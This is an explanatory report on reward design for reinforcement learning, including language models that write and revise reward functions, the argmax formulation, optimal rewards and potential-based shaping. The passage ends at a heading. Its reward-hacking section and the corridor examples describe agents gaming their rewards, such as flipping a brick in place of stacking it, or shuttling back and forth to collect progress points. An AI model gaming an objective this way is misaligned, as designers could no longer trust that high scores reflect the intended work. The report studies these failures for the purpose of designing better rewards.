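# Reward design for reinforcement learning with language models: choosing the reward that trains the best agent

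## What is a reward function, and why is it hard to write one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving a score, without being shown the correct move. Over thousands or millions of attempts, its behaviour shifts towards whatever earned higher scores. The reward function is the rule that computes the score. A person usually writes it, often in a few lines of code, and a small mistake can ruin the trained behaviour. Reward design means choosing the rule so that the behaviour that scores highest is also the behaviour the designer wanted. This work is slow and easy to get wrong, and since 2023 researchers have increasingly used language models to write candidate reward functions and revise them after each round of training.

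### An arm, a cube and a score

A simulated robot arm has to pick up a small cube from a table and hold it at a marked height. The program that controls the arm is the agent. Everything else, including the arm's joints and motors, the table, the cube and the simulated physics, is the environment. About twenty times a second, the agent receives the state, a list of numbers such as the joint angles and the positions of the cube and the target. It then outputs an action, which here is a set of motor commands. The environment advances one step and returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, now usually a neural network. One attempt at the task, from reset to time limit, is an episode.

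Training does not chase the reward of any single step. It tries to raise the return, which is the total reward over the episode, usually with discounting, so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 per step, continued forever, has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

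At the start of training, the policy is close to random and the arm flails. The learning algorithm collects a batch of episodes, compares their returns, and adjusts the network to make actions that led to better returns than usual more likely. Then it collects another batch with the adjusted policy. Because the algorithm learns from differences in return, it cannot distinguish promising movements from useless ones if every episode earns the same return.

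### Two rewards for the same task

The obvious reward for the cube is a direct transcription of the goal:

R = 1 if the gripper holds the cube at the target, and 0 otherwise.

This is a sparse reward, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. It is hard to misread, but it gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. An arm that moves at random will rarely close its gripper around the cube, and will even more rarely carry the cube to the right place, so nearly every early episode returns zero.

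When the reward comes only with success, learning depends on how likely the agent is to succeed by chance. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to handle Lego bricks. With a reward of 1 for raising a brick more than 3 cm above the table and 0 otherwise, their best settings produced the first successful policies after about 300,000 interactions. When the arm had to pick up the brick and stack it on a second one, and was rewarded only for the finished stack, it made no progress. The sparse reward did work when they started episodes partway through successful runs, but those runs came from a controller that had already learned the task.

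*Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same simulated arm twice on each of four tasks, such as putting a banana on a box, and changed only the reward between the two runs. The sparse reward gave 1 for success at the last step of the episode. After three million steps, the arms trained on it did not even reach the object from an ordinary starting position, although a tenth of their training episodes had begun with the object already in the gripper above the goal.

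The usual remedy is a dense reward, which gives a signal at most steps by adding partial credit for progress. For the cube it might be

R = w₁ · (1 − tanh(10d)) + w₂ · grasped + w₃ · lifted

where d is the distance in metres from gripper to cube, "grasped" and "lifted" are each 1 when true and 0 when false, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts. The reaching term has the form that *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) used for a block-lifting arm. It is about 0.005 when the gripper is 30 cm away, 0.24 at 10 cm and 0.80 at 2 cm, so even a clumsy movement in the right direction earns slightly more than one in the wrong direction, and the learning algorithm has its differences.

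Partial credit creates its own problem, because the agent can collect it without finishing the task. In robosuite, a simulation package for robot arms, the dense version of the cube-lifting task offers up to 1 per step for reaching, 0.25 for grasping and 1 for lifting. An arm that grips the cube but leaves it on the table can collect 1.25 of a possible 2.25 at every step, or 56% of the maximum. Lifting the cube would earn more, but to discover this, an arm that has settled into gripping must try movements that risk dropping the cube, and training may never lead it to do so.

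The Lego arm stalled in this way. When Popov and colleagues rewarded it for reaching the brick, grasping it and finishing the stack, it quickly learned to grasp but got no further. It learned the whole task only after they added a reward that grew smoothly as the brick in the gripper approached its target position. The dense reward that Chopra and colleagues wrote also failed to teach an arm to complete its tasks. The arm learned to reach the object in all four tasks and lifted the banana in 119 of 128 trials, but it stopped short of grasping in the other three tasks and completed none of the four. Three million steps may have been too few. The tasks were feasible, since policies that learned from scripted demonstrations instead of a reward succeeded in 91% of trials.

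A small change to the rules can cause a worse problem than a stall. In robosuite an episode runs for a fixed number of steps, so an arm that has lifted the cube keeps earning 2.25 per step. Suppose a designer decides to end the episode as soon as the cube is lifted. Lifting now earns 2.25 only once, while gripping the cube on the table earns 1.25 per step until the episode ends, for a discounted total of about 125 in a long episode at γ = 0.99. The policy with the highest return now never lifts the cube, and a perfect learning algorithm would find it. Popov and colleagues had a similar problem. Their arm held on to its brick because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

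### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score through behaviour the designer did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, collects around sixty examples of behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective but misses its purpose. The article uses its title as the name for this broader category.

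Their leading example comes from the same Lego experiments. The designers wanted the red brick on top of the blue one. For one part of the reward, they measured the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching it. Stacking the brick raises that face by the height of one brick, but so does turning the brick upside down where it lies. Flipping is far easier, and the arm learned to do that. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. These conditions are easy to write down after seeing the flipped brick but hard to think of beforehand.

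The flipped brick is a different kind of failure from the cube that stays on the table under robosuite's original rules. The arm that left the cube on the table had not found a way to get a better available score, so a stronger learning algorithm might help. The arm that flips its brick already does what the reward function scores highly, and a stronger algorithm would only learn to do so sooner. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that errors in the reward matter more as learning algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may discover an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

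### Writing rewards by hand

Designers usually write reward functions by trial and error. They choose the quantities that seem to matter, guess a weight for each, and train an agent. Then they watch some rollouts (recorded runs of the trained policy), change whichever parts of the reward seem responsible for the faults they see, and train again.

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes this process for Sony AI's driving agent in the racing game Gran Turismo. A reward for progress along the track taught the agent to drive fast, but it learned to follow quick opponents because following earned plenty of progress and overtaking risked a collision. The designers then added a reward for passing. Reward design does not always take many revisions. For its Dota 2 system, OpenAI had experts in the game set the reward weights at the start and reported changing them only a handful of times.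 When the same team rewarded only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower.

Much of the guesswork is in choosing the weights, and designers who want the same behaviour choose very different ones. robosuite gives reaching and lifting the same maximum reward. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, another training environment for the same task, weights reaching at 1.5 and lifting at 30. The task description doesn't show which weighting is better, and the only sure way to find out is to train an agent on each.

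Training one lifting policy takes about six hours on a single graphics card, with 512 copies of the scene running at once, according to NVIDIA's tutorial for Isaac Lab - Arena's *Franka Lift Object Task*. At that rate, testing fifty guesses at the reward function one after another would take twelve and a half days.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a small spacecraft between two flags. Five of them saw pairs of video clips, an expert's preference within each pair, and the return that their current weights gave to each clip. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, but agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in only 20% of attempts, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With only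 five people, those figures almost certainly mean that one reward nearly always worked and the other four nearly always failed. The other six participants also saw a running score of how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences. Agents trained on their rewards landed in 63% of attempts, though these participants still made 44 adjustments on average. To keep the sessions short, the researchers trained no agents until the participants had finished, so the study measures how hard it is to guess good weights from clips, without the chance to correct them after watching a trained agent. Correcting a reward that way can cause other problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, for example, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) documented experts choosing rewards that suited only one learning algorithm.

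### Handing the writing to a language model

Attempts to automate this routine are older than language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, traces them back to 2009. Some programs used a kind of artificial evolution to create small reward formulas, which could produce almost any formula but required testing a great many. Others tuned the weights of terms a person had already chosen, which took less computation but could not add a term the person had left out.

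With language models that write code, the search for a reward can start from a sentence. For the cube, the designer might supply an instruction to lift it and hold it at the green marker. The model receives this sentence along with information about the environment, often its source code, which it can use to identify the variables that store the positions of the cube and the gripper. It returns a candidate reward as a Python function, perhaps with separate terms for reaching, lifting and holding. If the environment comes with a hand-written reward, the researchers withhold it so that the model cannot copy it.

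A language model can also revise the reward. After an agent has trained on a candidate reward, the model receives a report on the result, which may be a success rate, a record of how each term of the reward changed during training, or a plain-language remark that the cube reaches the right height and then drops. A sensible response to that remark is to increase the reward for holding the cube, and a language model can make that edit as readily as a person can. Eureka, which much of the later work builds on, runs this cycle with several candidates at a time.

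Training still uses the most resources. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example in which the model proposes ten candidate rewards in each of five rounds, and each candidate needs a training run of a million steps. That makes fifty runs, the same as the number of adjustments the unaided practitioners made, but the ten runs in a round can happen in parallel and nobody has to watch them. Of the fifty trained arms, some lift the cube, some grip it but leave it on the table, and some may have found a loophole like the flipped brick.

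Someone then has to define what makes one of the fifty rewards the best, and be able to tell which one it is. The rest of this report is about these two problems.

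## How does choosing a reward become an argmax?

A designer cannot rank fifty trained arms by the returns they earned in training. Each arm earned its return under its own reward function, and each reward function has its own scale, so a return of 900 may belong to an arm that fumbles the cube and a return of 40 to one that lifts it every time. The designer needs a score that applies to every arm in the same way, whatever reward it learned from. That score is the fitness, F. For the cube it might be the success rate, so that an arm that holds the cube at the marker in eight of ten test episodes has F = 0.8. The best reward is the one whose trained arm has the highest fitness on average. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* states this reward design problem in one line:

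R* ∈ argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[F(A_M(R))]

### Reading the formula

In this expression, R is one candidate reward, and 𝓡 is the set of all candidates, which could be three formulas or every reward function that someone could write in Python. M is the environment. A is the learner, meaning the whole training procedure, including its algorithm, settings and number of training steps. Training with R in M produces a policy, A_M(R), and F gives that policy a numerical score. The reward affects the score only through the policy, so a clumsily written reward that trains the arm to lift the cube beats an elegant one that doesn't.

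E stands for expectation, which here is the average fitness the designer would see if they repeated the training and testing endlessly. Each training run starts from random network weights and the arm explores at random, so the same reward can train it well under one random seed and poorly under another. Test results also vary, because the cube may start in a different place each episode.

Argmax is short for "argument of the maximum". The maximum is the highest score in a set, and the argmax is whatever produced it. If a reward for reaching leads to an average fitness of 0.2, while a reward for lifting and a reward for holding both lead to 0.75, then the maximum is 0.75 and the argmax is the set that contains the lifting and holding rewards. The sign ∈ means "is a member of" and allows for such ties. The whole line means that R-star is any candidate reward whose trained policy has the highest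 average fitness.

### Three rewards for a corridor

In an invented example, an agent stands in a corridor one cell wide, with a goal five cells ahead and open floor behind. It can move forward, back, left or right, but moving left or right only bumps it into a wall and wastes a step. An episode ends at the goal or after 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to arrive quickly, so she sets the fitness F to 1 − steps/20, or 0 if the agent never reaches the goal. Walking straight to the goal takes five steps and gives F = 0.75, the highest fitness possible.

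The designer has three candidate rewards. The goal reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. After every step, the distance reward subtracts one point for each cell that remains on the way to the goal. The progress reward is 1 for each step closer and 0 for each step back.

Under the distance reward, an agent that walks straight to the goal loses 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10 points, and one that stands still for the whole episode loses 100. Every detour loses more points, so the policy with the highest return goes straight to the goal.

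An agent can exploit the progress reward by delaying its arrival at the goal. Walking straight there earns 5 points and ends the episode. An agent that stops one cell short and moves back and forth earns a point on every other step. In 20 steps it can make 12 forward moves and 8 backward ones, which earns 12 points but gives a fitness of F = 0. If it enters the goal on the nineteenth step, it still earns 12 points, and F = 0.05. No policy earns more than 12 points, so a perfect learner with a discount factor close to 1 ends up with a fitness of at most 0.05.

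The goal reward has no loophole. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more than a late one, so its best policy also goes straight. But like the sparse cube reward, it is rarely earned by chance. An agent that moves at random reaches the goal within 20 steps in only about 12% of episodes. With a training budget of five episodes, there is about a 54% chance that none is rewarded and the policy stays random, with an average fitness of about 0.04. Even if a single success were enough to teach the learner to walk straight, the expected fitness would be 0.54 × 0.04 + 0.46 × 0.75, or about 0.37. The distance reward is dense, and five episodes may well be enough for it to reach 0.75.

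With a budget of five episodes, the distance reward is the only winner. With thousands of episodes, the goal reward also reaches 0.75 and ties for first place. The goal reward's code and F are the same in both cases, but the result differs because the training budget is part of A.

### How the formula developed

The formula is older than language models that write code. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, were interested in why animals find some things rewarding, and they put evolution in the designer's place. They draw an environment at random from a distribution, let an agent live and learn in it with a given reward function, and record its history from the first step to the last. Fitness is a score for that entire history. A longer account by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes the optimal reward as

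r* = argmax over r of E_env E_h [F(h)]

where the outer average runs over environments and the inner one over the histories h that an agent might live through in each. In one of their experiments the environment is a grid of 36 cells with two boxes of food in two of its four corners, which makes six possible layouts. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats in its lifetime. A reward that leads to plenty of food only when the boxes are close together will lose to one that works fairly well in all six layouts.

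Because F covers the whole history, every meal the agent misses while it is still learning counts against the reward. This is appropriate for an animal or a robot that has to learn while it works, but less appropriate for the simulated arm, because dropping a virtual cube during training does no harm.

Most of the language-model work uses the version in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which defines a reward design problem as a single environment M, a space of reward functions, a learner and a fitness function F. F scores the finished policy, so the designer can test it on new episodes after training and use whatever score a benchmark already supplies. This version no longer gives credit for learning quickly or safely, apart from the limit set by the training budget. It also doesn't favour a reward that would work on a heavier cube, unless the designer has built that variety into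 M.

In what Ma and colleagues call the reward generation problem, the task is given as a sentence and the reward must be returned as code. The set 𝓡 is then open-ended and far too large to try in full. The sentence and F also both describe the task, since the sentence guides how the candidates are written and F determines which one wins. Suppose the sentence asks for a cube held at the marker, but F counts any episode in which the cube reaches the marker's height as a success. A reward that trains the arm to throw the cube into the air could then win.

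Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, write the same argmax for their system, LEARN-Opt, but F may come either from a person or from a language model that works from a description of the task. A generated F extends the formula to tasks for which nobody has a metric, but the designer loses a fixed point of comparison. If the generated F is wrong, the search will maximise the wrong thing. The expectation sign is missing from both Eureka's and LEARN-Opt's statements of the goal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes it, which matters a good deal when each candidate gets only one or a few training runs.

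### A training run inside every guess

A policy is good or bad only with respect to some reward. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) points out that the search for a good policy therefore has to sit inside the search for a good reward. Each step of the outer search selects a reward to test, and the inner search is an ordinary training run with that reward. The run must finish before we know anything about how good the reward is.

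The total compute is roughly the number of candidates multiplied by the compute for one training run. In the main experiments of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a typical search trains eight candidates in each of five rounds, or 40 policies, and then trains again on the best candidate. For two tasks, walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid robot, each search takes about 24 hours on an H200, a data-centre graphics card. Ma and colleagues generated up to 400 candidates per task, in five separate searches of 80. The food-box experiment covered 54,000 reward functions and averaged over 200 sampled environments, or more than ten million simulated lifetimes, which was feasible only because the world was so small.

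The designer could skip the search and use all the training episodes for one long run with the fitness measure itself as the reward. In the corridor, trying three rewards for five episodes each takes 15 episodes and finds the distance reward, which has a fitness of 0.75. Using all 15 on the goal reward, which is similar to F, gives an expected fitness of about 0.64 under the same generous assumption. With 30 episodes it would be about 0.73, so searching would have little advantage. Bratman and colleagues made this comparison with agents that plan their moves, allowing the same computing time per decision with and without a reward search. The agents did better with the search in several small test worlds and in the board game Othello. Planning agents are very different from a neural network that needs a million training steps, so the result does not carry over directly to the cube. Bratman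 and colleagues also note that a long search can still be worthwhile if the designer keeps using the reward for a long time.

The outer search takes a lot of computation partly because it usually has no gradient to follow. When a neural network learns, the gradient shows which way to adjust each of its weights. A reward function, however, affects the final fitness through a million steps of random exploration and network updates, so it is rarely practical to calculate how slightly increasing the reward for lifting would change the success rate. Adding a new term to the program is a discrete change, which a gradient can't describe. Most searches therefore treat training as a black box that takes a reward and returns a score.

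Sorg, Singh and Lewis describe an exception in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. Their agent uses a model of the environment to plan a few steps ahead, and the probability that it takes an action rises smoothly with the action's planned value. Its reward is a weighted sum of chosen features. A small change in one weight slightly changes the planned values, which changes the action probabilities and then the designer's return. The gradient is the product of the effect of the action probabilities on the designer's return and the effect of the reward weights on those probabilities. The method uses this gradient to adjust the weights while the agent is acting. It could tune the weight on lifting the cube, but it could not add a missing term for holding it. In general, it finds only a local optimum.

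### Many rewards can win

Multiplying the distance reward by ten makes every return in the corridor ten times larger but doesn't change the order of the policies, so a perfect learner would pick the same route. If one reward is in the argmax, so are infinitely many rescaled copies of it, at least for learners that are unaffected by scale. Real learners may be affected, since Booth and colleagues suggest, for example, that one with a high learning rate might have trouble converging when the rewards are large.

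*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* notes that adding a constant to the reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, which is true for the agents in the paper because they all live for a fixed number of steps. In the corridor, where arrival ends the episode, adding a constant can change the best behaviour. If we add 5 points per step to the distance reward, an agent that walks straight to the goal earns 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while one that stops one cell short and bumps into the wall until time runs out earns 74.

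Because many different rewards can win, a search can succeed without rediscovering the reward that the benchmark's designers wrote, called the reference reward here. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested this using a distance between reward functions that ignores some of the differences that do not affect the best policy. A distance of 0 means that two rewards favour the same policies, and unrelated rewards score around 0.7. On ten robot-arm tasks, the best rewards from three of the four search methods tested were about 0.2 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, so the language model had evidently understood the tasks. But among the rewards it wrote, those closer to the reference did not tend to get better benchmark scores. The rank correlation was −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on four other control tasks, where 0 means no relation. Later rounds of revision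 also did not generally bring the rewards closer to the reference.

### Best for which learner, and out of which candidates?

The corridor's progress reward fails only when the learner gives enough weight to distant rewards. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 instead of 0.99. One cell from the goal, stepping forward earns 1 point immediately. Stepping back to begin a shuttle earns nothing now and then a point every other step, for a discounted total of at most 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.031 + …, or about 0.67. The learner therefore walks into the goal, and its fitness is 0.75, so the progress reward ties for the best despite its loophole.

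Booth and colleagues found the same kind of dependence with 5,196 reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent must drink before it can eat. They trained agents on each reward, ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate, then changed one setting of the learner and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. When they tried 107 rewards with four different learning algorithms, only one of the six pairs of algorithms had a tau above 0.2.

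Some of this disagreement must be noise, since each score was an average over only ten agents. The scores also summed performance over all of training, as in the original life-history version, so a setting that slowed learning would lower a reward's score even if the final policy was just as good. Still, the reward that wins with one learner is a risky choice for another. Booth and colleagues write a version of the argmax that averages over a distribution of learners and environments. It would favour rewards that work well across algorithms, but the designer would have to train agents on every candidate several times over.

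A strong learner can also make the choice of reward matter less. For its arm tasks, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used a common training algorithm at its default settings, because a stronger one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward. In the corridor, the choice also mattered less once the learner trained on the goal reward had thousands of episodes.

The search is also limited by its set of candidates, so one that trains 40 programs can return only the best of those 40. If the designer had thought only of the goal reward and the progress reward, one of those two would have won, and the designer could not have told from the result that a better one was missing. The food-box experiment had a similar limit even with 54,000 candidates, since all of them depended only on the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes, and ignored its position. Singh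 and colleagues admit that finding the true optimum is usually intractable, and say that their argument needs only rewards that do better than others.

### When the winner is merely lucky

The search can't compute the expectation in the formula exactly, so it trains one or a few policies for each candidate reward and uses the measured fitness as an estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest of many tends to overstate its candidate's true expected fitness.

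Suppose 16 candidate rewards all have a true expected fitness of 0.5, and each is used for one training run. If chance spreads the measured scores around 0.5 in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the 16 scores will average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.68. After four more rounds of 16 equally good candidates, the best score so far will average about 0.74. A chart of the best score would look like steady progress, even though the rewards had not improved.

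To see how much the winner's score was inflated, the designer can retrain on the winning reward with five new seeds and average only the new scores. The result will be close to 0.5. Another remedy is to train every candidate four times from the start. This halves the noise and lowers the winner's average score to about 0.59, but it takes 64 training runs instead of 16.

Ma and colleagues retrained on each of their final rewards five times before reporting results. But they took the best of ten checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) from each run, which reintroduces a little of the same bias. Since they did this for every method, it should distort the comparisons between methods less than it distorts the scores.

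Booth and colleagues corrected a striking result in the same way. One of their rewards scored 232,055 with one learning algorithm and 107 with another. The gap was large enough to catch their attention, and they ran the comparison 30 more times. The new averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, judging by the midpoints of the intervals they report. The difference was real, but only a little over half as large as it first appeared.

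Cardenoso and Caarls distinguish between keeping a trained policy and reusing the reward that produced it. A designer who needs only one working robot can keep the policy from a lucky run, provided that its score holds up in new test episodes, but training again later, perhaps on a different robot, requires a reward that works with other seeds. Cardenoso and Caarls used a single training seed throughout each search and then retrained on the final rewards with four new seeds. On a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet drawer, ten rewards from LEARN-Opt kept the drawer open for an average of 36% of the time with the original seed and 15% with the new ones. The results varied widely, and rewards from Eureka did slightly better with the new seeds, so this is weak evidence about either system.

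## Why is the best reward often not the fitness measure itself?

The designer already has a score that ranks trained agents, so the obvious proposal is to give the agent that score as its reward and skip the search. In the corridor this takes one line of code. If the agent loses 1/20 of a point at every step, an episode in which it arrives after k steps has a total of −k/20, and an episode in which it never arrives has a total of −1. Both totals equal F − 1. Without discounting, the policy with the highest return is therefore also the fittest, and a perfect learner would walk straight to the goal.

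Using F itself as the reward is the right choice when a sum of step rewards can reproduce F and the learner always finds the policy with the highest return. Real learners can fail to find that policy. In the corridor, an agent that moves at random usually runs out of time and loses the full point, and these identical returns give the learner no more to learn from than the zeros of the goal reward do.

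### Food, water and 3,240 rewards

Singh and colleagues, who defined the optimal reward in evolutionary terms, built a small world called Hungry-Thirsty to show how much a good reward can differ from the fitness measure. The agent lives on a 6 by 6 grid divided by barriers into four connected rooms. One randomly chosen corner has food, another has water, and both stay in place for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing itself, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.

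The agents used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates of how much future reward each action will bring in each state. The table took account of the agent's position, but the reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. A reward function was therefore just four numbers. The researchers tried 3,240 combinations of values between −1 and 1. For each one they kept the best result from a coarse range of learning rates and exploration rates, which makes it less likely that a good reward lost because of an unsuitable setting. The highest average fitness came from these values:

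| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The reward that copied F most directly, positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that it led to too little exploration. The estimates in the table start close to zero, and a small negative reward lowers the estimate for whatever the agent has just done, so untried actions look better. A reward that is never negative can't have this effect. The researchers also tested rewards that depended only on hunger but could be negative, with one free value for being hungry and another for not being hungry. Many rewards that also depended on thirst beat the best of these.

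In the winning reward, a hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step when it is also thirsty. This penalty helps because the benefit of a drink otherwise arrives late, if at all. Food and water are between 5 and 16 steps apart. Even an agent that drinks and heads straight for the food has only about a 59% chance of reaching it before thirst returns at the shortest distance, and about 19% at the longest. An exploring agent rarely heads straight there. If only food counts, the agent has to drink, walk to the food and eat before it can learn that drinking is worthwhile, and the learning algorithm must then pass that value back through the table from the food to the water. With the penalty, a drink improves the agent's reward on the next step.

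A large penalty for being hungry and thirsty discourages the agent from leaving the water to find food, because it must walk back thirsty. Suppose the penalty were 1 point per step instead of 0.05, and the food were five steps away. An agent that arrives in time can eat for roughly ten steps, earning 0.5 points on each, but on about four trips in ten it becomes thirsty before eating anything. It therefore earns about 3 points on an average trip and loses 5 walking back. It would get more reward by staying at the water and drinking, but its fitness would be zero. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, it would lose only a quarter of a point on the same walk.

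The search results fit this arithmetic. Every reward that did better than the best one that ignored thirst included a penalty for being thirsty, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some rewards kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives than the best reward did, but those agents didn't eat often enough.

In a variant of the food-box experiment, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so F was zero during that time whatever the agent did. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 per step instead of −0.05 when a box was half open. Agents trained on it learned to open boxes during the empty half of their lives, and they ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents whose reward depended only on hunger had to begin learning when the food appeared.

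### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

*The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral dissertation (Sorg, 2011), explains that a designed reward can improve on F only when the agent is limited. An agent that has unlimited computation and makes the best possible use of its observations already achieves the highest possible expected fitness with F as its reward. A different reward can help an agent that falls short of this, perhaps because it plans too few steps ahead, has too little time to learn or relies on a faulty model of its surroundings. Which reward helps depends on the limitation. If the candidate rewards include F, the true optimum is at least as good as F.

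In one of Sorg's experiments, a simulated bird lives in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The fitness measure F is the number of worms eaten. The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it sees a worm only when standing on it, and its model of the world doesn't record where it has already looked.

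With F as its reward, the bird ate an average of fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. It kept returning to the same spot because its model predicted food there. A bird that moved at random ate about 1,200. Sorg then added a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. With the best mixture, which weighted this bonus at 0.989 and eating at 0.147, the bird ate about 14,900 worms. An agent that kept proper track of where it had looked ate about 23,000, so the reward made up for much of the bird's missing memory.

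In another version, the bird could see the worm from anywhere but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. With zero steps of planning, it moved randomly under any reward. With eight or more, it could plan a route to every worm, so F was already optimal. The bonus helped at the depths in between, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

The best reward can even reverse the designer's preferences. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, eating a worm adds 0.04 to fitness and eating a fish adds 1, but to catch a fish the agent must carry a worm to the fishing spot without eating it. Learning to do this takes about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward was positive for eating worms and negative for eating fish, because an agent that learned to fish would have had too little time left to benefit. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the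 best reward penalized eating worms and rewarded eating fish. Agents trained on F itself, even with the best constant added to every reward, did not benefit from fishing until their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

These worlds are tiny, and Sorg chose the limitations to make the effect visible. With a capable enough learner, F can be the best reward. Booth and colleagues compared 107 rewards in a Hungry-Thirsty world, and F itself came first with two of their four learning algorithms, PPO and A2C.

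### Adding hints without changing the goal

A designer may be uneasy about a reward that penalises what she wants. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which bonuses she can add to a reward without changing the best policy.

The corridor's progress reward had the same danger. In lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes an earlier experiment in which a simulated cyclist, also rewarded for progress, rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The remedy is to subtract the bonus whenever the agent retreats, so that a step forward followed by a step back earns nothing extra.

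Potential-based shaping generalises this remedy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually an estimate of how close the state is to success. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original reward. Over an episode, the agent gains the potential of each state when it enters and loses it when it leaves. The factor γ makes the gain and the loss cancel after discounting. All that remains of the bonuses is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, s_T the last state and T the number of steps. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

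In the corridor, the designer could combine the penalty of 1/20 per step with a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, each step closer earns 1 point and each step away loses 1, so the learner gets useful feedback at every step. Every episode that reaches the goal collects 5 bonus points, so the step penalty still makes a fast route score higher than a slow one. An agent that shuttles back and forth and ends one cell short when time runs out collects only 4, which closes the loophole.

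Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. The designer needs to know more about her environment to rule this out.

Their guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly a learner finds it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that for Q-learning and similar methods, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the learner's initial estimates. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, but if the potential is misleading, the learner has to correct its errors. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, but finding those values would require solving the task.

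Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how the choice of potential affects learning. Their agent had to cross a 9 by 9 grid through the only gap in a line of lava, and it could see only nearby cells. They trained it ten times with each reward, for three million steps per run. With a reward only for reaching the goal, the agent succeeded in 76% of final tests. Adding a potential based on the shortest safe path raised this to 93%. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave 61%, but the runs varied so much that the drop from 76% may be due to chance.

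The straight-line potential clearly increased early deaths. In the first 500,000 steps, 53% of training episodes ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping. The potentials were negative everywhere except in final states, where they had to be zero. Falling into lava ends the episode, so it raised the potential to zero and earned a bonus. Halfway to the goal, that bonus was about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The bonuses in a fatal episode add up to the same discounted total as those in a successful one, so dying is never the best policy, but early in training the agent responds to the large immediate bonus.

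Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried rewarding progress without penalizing retreat, both in this task and in an easier one without lava. None of the 20 agents learned to reach the goal.

Rewards written by language models generally lack the guarantee that potential-based rewards carry, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes for its own generated rewards. For instance, they may include a bonus at every step, which can favour policies that delay finishing. Requiring every candidate to be potential-based would remove that risk but also shrink the set of candidates. Sorg found that for some limited agents, even the best potential-based reward does worse than the best reward of any form.

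### How experts choose rewards

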